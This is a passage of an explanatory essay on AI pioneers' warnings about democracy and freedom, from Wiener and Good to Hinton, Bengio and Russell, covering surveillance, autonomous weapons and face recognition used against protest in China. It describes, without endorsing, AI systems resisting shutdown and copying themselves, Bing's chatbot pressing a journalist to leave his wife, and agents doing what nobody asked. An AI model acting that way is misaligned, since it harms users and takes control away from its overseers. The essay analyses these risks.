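# What AI's pioneers warn about democracy and freedom, from everyday misuse to extreme outcomes

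## The warnings, the people who give them, and the kinds of harm they mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science of building machines that act intelligently. Since about 1950, some of its pioneers, the researchers whose work founded or shaped the field, have warned that such machines could weaken democracy and personal freedom. Some warnings concern things that already happen every day, such as fraudulent emails and faked videos of politicians. Others concern events that have never happened, up to humans losing control of the machines.

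Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make today's AI possible, covered the range from everyday misuse to extreme outcomes in fewer than 300 words at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December 2024. Hinton's *Banquet speech* (2024) opened with the good that AI could do if people share the gains in productivity equally. He then said that AI had already created divisive echo chambers by offering people content that makes them indignant, that authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and that criminals were using it for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Next he warned of new viruses and of weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. In the last paragraph, he said of machines more intelligent than people, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control."

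Hinton presented the echo chambers, surveillance and phishing as facts, the viruses and weapons as things that may come soon, and the question of control as open. He offered no evidence, as is normal in a banquet speech, so each claim needs checking separately.

### Who the pioneers are

Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied experimental psychology before taking a doctorate in AI. He shared the Nobel physics prize with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) credits him with the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network (a system loosely modelled on the brain) that learned to recognise characteristic features in examples. He also worked on backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Most neural networks now learn this way.

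Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. ACM (2019), the society of computer scientists that gives the award, credits Bengio with publishing a language model built on a neural network in 2000. His group later introduced a form of "attention", which lets a network give more weight to some parts of a text than to others, and he and Ian Goodfellow developed a type of network that can create original images. ACM credits LeCun with developing convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images, and with being the first to train one on handwritten digits.

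Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote an AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS* describes it as the standard text in the field, used at over 1,500 universities in 135 countries. His research includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.

LeCun does not share the alarm of Hinton, Bengio and Russell. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of human extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said that some high school students had become depressed over them. He advised readers to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has an interest too, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the limits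 he sees in today's models.

These careers qualify the four to judge only part of what they warn about. A warning about AI and democracy usually combines a claim about technology with a claim about voters. A researcher who has built networks that generate images is well placed to say that anyone will soon be able to make a convincing fake video of a candidate. But knowing how to train a network doesn't help the researcher judge whether the video will change how people vote. The evidence for that has to come from people who study elections.

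In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton says with some confidence that scientists understand the technology much better than politicians or the public do, though he adds that the scientists still disagree. He sometimes also makes predictions about politics, where his Nobel Prize gives him no added authority. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, reported his view that a Trump victory in that autumn's midterm elections would be the end of American democracy.

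LeCun has been more explicit about the limits of AI experts' authority, at least on jobs. When Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would wipe out half of some kinds of entry-level work, the news site Capacity quoted LeCun's reply: "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." (Sam is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.) According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, he referred people instead to economists such as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. This is good advice, but LeCun has not followed it himself. He told Axios that the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs was "ridiculously stupid".

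Technical authority also carries less weight on the most extreme warnings, because nobody has yet lived alongside machines more intelligent than people. Hinton said in the same interview that those who are sure of a good outcome and those who are sure of a takeover are both "crazy". People who shared a prize for the same body of work disagree this much, so having won it doesn't show that any of them is right.

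### The freedoms at stake

Bengio (2023) writes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that democracy requires giving everyone a voice, spreading out power, and using checks and balances to make decisions reflect the views of different citizens. Five more specific values and freedoms follow from this, and each depends on practical conditions that AI could upset.

Free and fair elections need an honest count and voters who can form their own judgement. To do that, voters need roughly accurate information about the candidates and some idea of who is talking to them. A thousand fake citizens on a social network can damage an election even if officials count every ballot correctly. This is one reason Russell asked the US Senate in July 2023 for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

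Free speech requires that people dare to speak as well as laws that let them. Bengio lists monitoring online discussion among the tools a government could use to tighten its hold on power. A government that can read everything its citizens write may not have to ban much, because people who expect to be read will censor themselves. Free speech therefore depends partly on privacy, which requires limits on who may collect and combine information about a person. Bengio points out that people hand over a lot of personal data online without necessarily understanding the possible consequences.

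Equal treatment needs institutions that treat similar cases the same way, and some way for outsiders to find out when they don't. Hinton gives the example of parole. If past boards released white prisoners and held black ones, a model that learns from their decisions will recommend the same. He worries about this less than many of his colleagues do, because researchers can freeze a model and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people change their behaviour when they know they are being measured. His argument is sound, but only if the model's owner lets somebody measure it.

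Checks on power work only if courts, legislatures and journalists can find out what powerful people are doing and stop them, and if nobody is strong enough to ignore their findings and rulings. Bengio worries that a few people in control of AI far more capable than any human would have more power than anyone in history.

### How the systems work

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In ordinary programming a person writes out the steps, but in a neural network a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the inputs produce the desired outputs, such as the label "cat" for pictures of cats. Engineers can read every number in the finished network and still be largely unable to explain why it gives the answers it does. Many of the warnings stem from this opacity, because it is hard to guarantee the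 behaviour of something that nobody designed in detail.

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, started his explanation with a program that counts pairs of words. It finds "happy birthday" far more often than "happy under", so it can guess what comes after "happy". Text written from such counts hardly looks like English. Text predicted from the three preceding words is reasonably grammatical but doesn't stay on one topic. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 preceding words and a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers, and its output was coherent over many paragraphs. Today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can take in far more text.

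To turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, next trained it on many thousands of conversations between paid people, one asking questions and the other playing a polite machine. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards for good results and adjusts itself to get more of them. Arthur Samuel used this method in the 1950s for a draughts program that learned to beat him. For ChatGPT, thousands of people ranked possible answers, the system derived a measure of quality from their rankings, and training pushed the model towards answers that scored well. Russell told the senators that this reduced but did not eliminate racist remarks and help with bioweapons.

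An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself. In a typical agent, a language model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a website or run a program. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. A person may see only the beginning and end of this process. This matters for safety because an agent's bad command takes effect at once, whereas someone has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it has any effect.

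Reinforcement learning and agents both raise the problem of misalignment, the gap between what people intend an AI system to do and what it pursues. In Bengio's explanation, Party A relies on Party B but cannot write down everything it expects of B in every circumstance. A capable B may then follow the letter of the instructions but violate their spirit. Economists know this problem from contracts between companies. In AI, A is a person and B is a machine. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too.

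The difficulty goes further with language models, because nobody specified a goal for them. People write to persuade, to sell or to win someone's love, and Russell suspects that a model trained to imitate their writing may also acquire those goals. He pointed to the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. In a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, it produced pages of declarations of love and messages telling him to leave his wife, however often he changed the subject. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. Russell's explanation is plausible, but it remained a conjecture because no one could look inside the model to check whether it had such a goal.

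### Three kinds of harm

In his 2023 essay, Bengio sorts the harms by whether anyone intended them and by whose aims conflict. The examples below come from the pioneers' warnings, except the case of the agents, which is from 2026.

| Kind of harm | Who is misaligned with whom | Everyday example | Extreme example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use as a weapon | The user with society | Phishing | A bioweapon made with AI's help |
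| Unintended harm by a tool | The AI with its user | A parole model that repeats old discrimination | Recommendation systems that polarise a whole society |
| Loss of control | The AI with both its user and society | Agents that do something no one asked for | An AI that copies itself across computers and resists shutdown |

When someone deliberately misuses an AI, it does what that person wants, so making it more obedient does not help the victims. Hinton said in 2024 that phishing attacks had gone up 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because language models make them more effective. He named no source for the figure, and his explanation was a guess. Mass surveillance is also a deliberate use of AI, although a government doing it would be unlikely to accept Bengio's description of the user as malicious.

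The evidence for unintended polarisation is weaker than some warnings make it sound. In his spoken statement to the Senate, Russell said without qualification that social media algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by manipulating people and polarising societies. In his written testimony for the same hearing, he said more carefully that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest this. He reasoned that an algorithm gets more clicks from users whose choices it can predict, and that people with extreme tastes are probably easier to predict, so the algorithm gains by moving users towards the extremes. He added that secrecy at the companies had prevented large experiments that could test this.

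Bengio's classification of polarisation as a conflict between the AI and its operator is also debatable. An algorithm that gets a company the clicks it wants is working as intended. If the company's managers know about the polarisation and carry on, the conflict is between the company and everyone else, and a better algorithm will not resolve it unless somebody makes the company use it.

Loss of control differs from the other two kinds of harm in that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Bengio argues that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, because a system that is switched off cannot achieve anything. An AI that acquired this secondary goal would resist attempts to shut it down, and might copy itself to other machines and seek electricity and other resources to keep running. He allows that a person could also cause loss of control on purpose by setting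 such a system loose. Llaneras (2026), in *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, reported a modest real case from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of agents did something no one had asked them to do. Llaneras argues that the intelligence and the danger have the same origin, because an agent that can find its own way to a result can also find ways that its owner would have forbidden.

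The three kinds of harm differ by intent, and each can be mild or severe, although Hinton's speech may suggest a ranking because its list of risks begins with indignant social media users and ends with the fate of humanity. Deliberate misuse ranges from one stolen password to a pandemic, and loss of control can be as minor as an agent deleting the wrong files. If an armed drone kills a hundred people at a rally, the deaths are the same whether a general ordered them, the software mistook the rally for a military column, or the drone ignored an order to return. But the remedy has to start with the general in the first case, the testing of the software in the second, and the means of stopping the machine in the third.

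## 1948 to 1976: the first warnings from the founders of computing

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started warning about computers when only a handful existed. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, developing mathematics to predict where a plane would be by the time a shell reached it. After the war he refused military work and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his account of moving from the greatest secrecy to "a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology.

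### A machine that governs by prediction

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, reviewed Wiener's first book on cybernetics for the newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The headline, in the English version given by Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, was "Towards the machine of government?" Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

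Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information, such as data on production and the market, combine it with average human psychology, and work out what was most likely to happen next. He knew that human behavior is less regular than numerical data, but the machine would need only probabilities, which the anti-aircraft predictor already used.

Dubarle used John von Neumann's theory of games to explain how prediction could give a state power. The theory treats a conflict as a game in which each player chooses a strategy with the others' strategies in mind. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. Because it could beat anyone, it could offer everyone a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation" and would not need violence. Suppose a miners' union is considering a strike, and the government can estimate that its members will hold out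 for nine weeks. The government stores ten weeks' coal and lets the union know. The miners keep their legal right to strike, but it is no longer useful to them.

Dubarle saw two obstacles. The machine would have to gather and process an enormous amount of information quickly. Its predictions would also not stay accurate, because people change the rules of the game as they play and react to each result. His example was the American election of 1948, in which the Gallup Poll had picked the wrong winner. He thought the predictions could be stable only if the mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or if they trusted a few privileged players to decide for them. A government can bring about either condition. When it censors the news, it makes its citizens easier to predict as well as easier to deceive. Dubarle feared that this would end in a world state "worse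 than hell for every clear mind".

Wiener feared that one person or a small group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders without such machines would still govern by methods as narrow and indifferent as a machine's. He did not fear that the machine would take over by itself, and in the 1954 edition of his book he called it far too crude for that. He added that armies, corporations and government bureaus that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" are machines too.

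He thought people had been protected so far because no machine could yet take account of the huge range of things human beings might do, and that a machine could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost vanished. This is much less reassuring about the small group than about the machine, because by Dubarle's reasoning a government only has to foresee more than its opponents can, not what every citizen will do. The volume of information was also a weaker protection than it looked, because handling it was an engineering problem that engineers had gone a long way towards solving by the 2010s.

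Wiener also claimed that a sort of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of planners who applied game theory mechanically. He thought the Russians had improved on the theory by accounting for how easily their opponents tired. He said the evidence lay in deeds rather than words, but didn't say which deeds.

Wiener was right to look first at who would own the machines, but his economic forecasts were worse. In the same book, he expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour, and in an old news report that Afflictor reposted, he estimated that the new tools would take 10 or 20 years to become established. Factories still employ people for repetitive work more than seventy years later.

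Most of his scientific colleagues did not engage with this. According to Steve Heims's introduction to a reprint of the book, they were offended or embarrassed, above all by his refusal to do military work, and saw him as an eccentric to be taken seriously only on mathematics.

### A purpose that nobody can correct in time

By the end of the 1950s Wiener had become more worried about the machines themselves, because some of them could now learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used game-playing programs as his main example. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces it has gained and how freely its pieces can move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games to work out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After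 10 to 20 hours of this, a draughts program could beat the person who had written it.

His argument has four premises:

1. A machine that learns can develop strategies that its designer did not foresee.
2. It works so much faster than people that they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished.
3. People can correct a machine only if they learn in time that something is going wrong.
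4. The machine pursues the purpose its designers gave it, which may not be what they want.

If all four hold, people can safely correct the purpose only before they switch the machine on. Wiener concluded that they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He supported the third premise with a comparison from medicine. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help people who don't know that they should use it.

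His fourth was about nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. The designers would have to use a war game with scoring rules. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. Russell later described this King Midas problem to the US Senate.

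Many people at the time would have rejected the first premise. They said that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and concluded that people would always stay in charge. Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that they might understand it too late. He was less convincing when he said that the draughts programs had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. The makers couldn't predict the moves, but they had chosen the factors that the programs weighed and could turn the programs off at any time. Wiener's argument depends on the machine having fast and irreversible effects in the world, which a draughts program doesn't have.

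Wiener reported that friends in the field expected a program to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast himself. According to a note on an annotated copy of his paper, it took roughly 23 years.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Neither of Wiener's arguments requires a machine cleverer than people overall, but Alan Turing had considered such a machine in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's view that once machines could think they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned this into a step-by-step argument.

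Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The collection of Good's quotations on organism.earth leaves out this proviso, although safety depends on it.

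Despite the proviso, Good was mostly an enthusiast. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Three years before, Good (1962) had described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

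The definition makes the first step of the argument hard to deny, because a machine that is worse than people at designing machines isn't ultraintelligent. The explosion also requires that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units, however many generations of machines there are. If every redesign adds the same amount, the gain has no limit. Good gave no strong reason to expect the second pattern over the first. He admitted that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, as a company can be too large to run, but he thought such a limit was unlikely.

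An associate editor of the 1962 book objected, in a bracketed note after Good's essay, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very intelligent machine would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, is odd, but the objection is a good one because intelligence cannot replace an experiment that takes ten years to run.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested half-jokingly, the two machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other, which might lead to world government. Dubarle had imagined much the same arrangement, but he saw it as hell. Good did not say how citizens could overrule the machine or the officials in charge of it.

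In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. He got both dates wrong but was largely right about the design. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected people to train machines partly by rewarding them, as the makers of today's language models do. His argument became prominent again in 2023, when several leading researchers changed their minds about the risk of losing control of AI.

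### Weizenbaum and the decisions to keep from computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, came to his warning through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out phrases the user had typed and turning them into questions. A therapist of this kind can say little and let the patient supply the content, so the program needed no knowledge of the world.

Lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* list three reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to talk to the program in private, some therapists proposed automated therapy, and others believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language. *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* quotes him as writing that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is a strong word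 for what he had seen, and he based it on observation rather than an experiment. But he had noticed a real effect, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports a later case in which OpenAI's own head of safety described an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT a few days after it gained a voice.

Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarizes his argument that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Weizenbaum also argues that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. He concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathizing with them.

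In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no limit on how intelligent computers could become. But he held that they would learn from a different life than a human one, so their intelligence would remain "alien" to some human concerns. He would therefore have opposed machine psychotherapy however good the technology became. He feared that even if patients felt better, the treatment would teach them to see themselves as mere objects.

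John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, disagreed. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed to people who are both deaf and blind, whose view of the world is surprisingly similar to everyone else's despite their very different experience. The example shows that understanding can survive the loss of two senses, but it does not settle the matter for computers, because these people still have human bodies and grow up among other humans. Buchanan, also at Stanford, attacked the other premise. He wrote that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous units, "as in voting". Equal treatment often requires an official to ignore most of what makes someone a whole person.

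Weizenbaum's second argument does not depend on what computers can understand. He argued that programs were becoming so complex that nobody knew the basis for their decisions, and that the managers and doctors who used them no longer felt responsible for the results. If nobody can explain a decision or answer for it, the person it affects has no one to appeal to. Buchanan accepted that this was a great shortcoming. He wanted programs that could show their line of reasoning, and managers who were able and willing to overrule them. That remedy was sensible for programs whose rules people had written out, but it is much harder to apply to neural networks, where Weizenbaum's concern still applies.

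Buchanan and McCarthy, both at Stanford, also asked who would decide which research was out of bounds. Weizenbaum had called some projects obscene, and wanted scientists to give up work with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. Buchanan replied that almost any interesting research has unforeseeable effects. McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and feared that Weizenbaum was helping people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. Weizenbaum had asked scientists to consult their consciences and had not called for censorship, but Buchanan did not feel safer knowing that a stranger had followed this advice.

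Weizenbaum used speech recognition as his example of a project to avoid. The Defense Department was paying for the research and, he wrote, saw it as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. He also expected governments and other large organisations to use it for eavesdropping. McCarthy took him to mean that the department was funding the work for eavesdropping. Weizenbaum denied saying this. He was predicting what people would do with the technology once they had it.

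A person needs an hour to listen to an hour of telephone calls, so a government that wants to hear everybody needs a huge number of listeners. A computer that turns speech into text removes that limit. Weizenbaum cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He inferred that only technical difficulties kept telephone calls out of the operation. The report showed that the agency wanted to collect messages in bulk, but it did not show that the agency would have ignored every legal limit on listening to calls.

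He overestimated the price of speech recognition. According to another set of lecture notes, the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, he thought a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, but speech recognition now runs on an ordinary phone. Deaf people can read live captions of a conversation, and anyone can cheaply search a million recorded calls.

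## 2014 to 2022: surveillance and automated decisions become real

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on very large sets of examples, made speech recognition cheap and computers good at recognising faces. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, dates its breakthrough to about 2011, when it began to bring dramatic gains in recognising speech and objects and in translating languages. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the best systems' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had risen from about 70% to 98% in roughly five years, compared with about 95% for people.

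### How computers came to watch whole populations

Before this, governments had too few people to watch cameras and listen to calls. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, read letters, monitored calls and hid cameras in flats and hotels. This took a huge staff, though most historians count far fewer informants than the estimate Russell repeats, which is more than a quarter of working-age adults. Even with that staff, the Stasi began to receive more information than any human organisation could handle.

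Face recognition removes much of this labour. A neural network turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. During training, engineers adjust the network until two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The police store the lists for the people they are looking for. When someone walks past a camera, the software computes the list for that face, measures its distance from each stored list, and raises an alert if any distance is below a set threshold. Each comparison takes only a little arithmetic, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of faces already checked.

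An analyst can then link these sightings to transcribed telephone calls and other records. Russell points out that phones and internet-connected cars reveal where people are, and that companies collect and sell data on what people buy, whom they call and what they do online. When these records share a name or number, the analyst can match them to find out, for example, who was near the main square on Saturday and which of those people called each other that evening. Brundage and colleagues expected governments to use such networks of contacts to identify likely leaders of opposition groups, and to use software to choose which video clips a human agent should watch.

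Police were soon buying these systems on a very large scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

### A thousand false matches in a million

Most of a matcher's alerts can be false even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, because few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose the police scan a million people, ten of whom are on their wanted list. If the matcher catches nine of the ten, it also flags about 1,000 innocent people. Only nine of the 1,009 alerts are correct, so an officer who treated every alert as proof would be wrong more than 99% of the time. At the same rate, a system that scanned 30 million people would flag about 30,000 innocent ones.

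The calculation assumes that 0.1% is the chance of a mistake per person. If it is instead the chance per comparison, a watch list of 100 faces gives the software 100 chances to mistake each passer-by for somebody else. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the software flags about 95,000 innocent people per million scanned. The police can require a closer match, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. They can also have an officer check each alert. The best systems now make far fewer mistakes than in this example, but the number of innocent people they flag still grows with the number they scan.

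False matches matter most where the police have to justify an arrest to a court. A government that wants to frighten its opponents has less reason to worry about false matches, because arresting the wrong person still reminds everyone else of the cameras.

### The warnings of 2015 to 2019

Weapons were the first issue that AI researchers protested in large numbers. On 28 July 2015, Russell and fellow AI researcher Toby Walsh presented an open letter on AI weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 by January 2016.

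The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. It said such weapons were feasible within years. The letter granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but said this would also make it easier to go to war. Its main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain. If one major military power developed them, others would follow and mass-produce them, and the weapons would eventually reach the black market. The letter listed "dictators wishing to better control their populace" among the likely buyers. It asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human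 control.

Russell's book explains why a dictator would want autonomous weapons. Each rifle needs a person to fire it, but an army with autonomous weapons could kill more people just by buying more weapons. They would also not refuse orders, which matters to anyone planning to seize power. Russell adds that the weapons could select victims by uniform, age, skin colour or face, so a government with a surveillance database of faces could use it to find targets.

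The letter's signatories were encouraged by the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which most chemists and biologists had supported. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because small drones use the same cameras, chips and motors as consumer products, and the low cost that worried the signatories also makes a ban hard to verify.

Brundage and colleagues dealt more directly with surveillance. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They observed that governments could already gather data on most citizens, but that many authoritarian regimes could not afford to use it efficiently, and that AI would reduce the cost. They suggested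 several ways to protect public debate in democracies, such as better detection of forgeries, but thought that preventing authoritarian governments from making full use of AI would be even harder. They also acknowledged that the same surveillance tools can catch terrorists.

In his chapter on misuse, Russell writes that a government could use all this knowledge for automated blackmail. A program would read someone's messages, find something embarrassing and demand money or obedience. Money is an ideal reward for reinforcement learning, so the program would quickly improve at finding victims and choosing threats. When Russell suggested this to a computer security expert in early 2015, the expert said it was already happening.

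A government could also score its citizens and reward or punish them accordingly. Russell compares this to training an algorithm, with citizens in the algorithm's place. He expects it to fail at its own aim because of Goodhart's law, which says that people tend to work towards a measure instead of what it is meant to measure. Someone who visits a sick friend for points is no longer being kind, and someone who praises the government for points may not be loyal. This is a good objection to a government that wants better citizens, but a much weaker one to a government that only wants people to stop protesting in public, since outward obedience is enough for that.

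### What face recognition did to protest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps a government suppress unrest. They used a global database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from China's 7,837 face-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.

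They first found that Chinese prefectures, which are smaller than provinces but larger than counties, bought more face recognition from these companies in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures typically vary), security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

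Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The researchers used the weather, which the police don't control. A statistical procedure combined 18 weather measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then compared how much unrest these conditions produced in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI and in places where they had bought little.

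Conditions that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher. For example, conditions that would lead to eight extra incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI would lead to about six in a prefecture one standard deviation above average. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half.

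Other differences between prefectures could have produced this result, since nobody assigned the AI at random. The researchers checked two likely explanations. AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so a generally modern local government doesn't seem to explain the result. Earlier unrest by itself also didn't make later unrest less sensitive to the weather. The evidence is still not overwhelming, because the basic estimate for AI alone meets only the looser of the usual standards of statistical significance, although two of the three versions with other controls meet the stricter one.

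The news reports are another weak point, because they will understate unrest if surveillance also discourages people from reporting protests. The researchers replied that Chinese censors have generally not targeted this kind of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

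The government's purchases also helped the industry. A company that won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on controlling protest can therefore pay for better products that other governments can buy.

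Uganda's government used face recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, according to an article by the journalist Stephen Kafeero summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Officials were also exploring links between the system and the tax and immigration authorities. The summary gives no number of arrests, so it doesn't show how much difference the technology made.

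### Are the cameras and the police enough?

A sceptic can reasonably say that repression comes from cameras, police and the absence of independent courts, and that people attribute it to AI because AI sounds impressive. Even where police use face recognition, officers make the arrests, and the Stasi terrified East Germany without any AI.

*Global AI Ethics* (2019) argues that the Chinese government routinely overstates its technological abilities. Its examples include police smart glasses that needed a person to stand still for several seconds, and billboards showing the faces of jaywalkers, which people had picked out by hand from photographs. Exaggerated claims can still keep people at home if they believe them.

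The Chinese data do not support the sceptic on cameras, because high-resolution cameras without face recognition did not reduce later unrest. Police departments also hired fewer people a year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. If extra officers had been the reason unrest fell, hiring should have risen.

AI also lets police choose whom to watch and whom to visit. Suppose a city has 10,000 hours of video from a rally and 20 officers to watch it. Working 40 hours a week, they would need more than twelve weeks to watch it once, and they would recognise few of the faces. With face-matching software and the national identity photographs, they could have a list of names that evening and visit people one at a time, at home, where no crowd is watching. They could also keep the video and search it again five years later, after the government had banned a party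 that was legal on the day of the rally.

Prediction lets a government act even earlier. In Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes*, Elizabeth Kerley of the International Forum for Democratic Studies feared that mass data collection would help aspiring autocrats anticipate and defuse public anger without tolerating free speech or competitive elections. Dubarle feared something similar in 1948, but a government no longer has to estimate how long the miners as a group will stay on strike, because it can try to find the few people organising the strike.

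The sceptic is right that the effect depends on who controls the police. Democracies use the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a 2025 British government announcement of live face recognition to catch "high-harm offenders". A British suspect can challenge an arrest in court. The Chinese study measured the effect under a government that faces no such check, so its numbers would not carry over to Britain unchanged.

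### Biased and automated decisions

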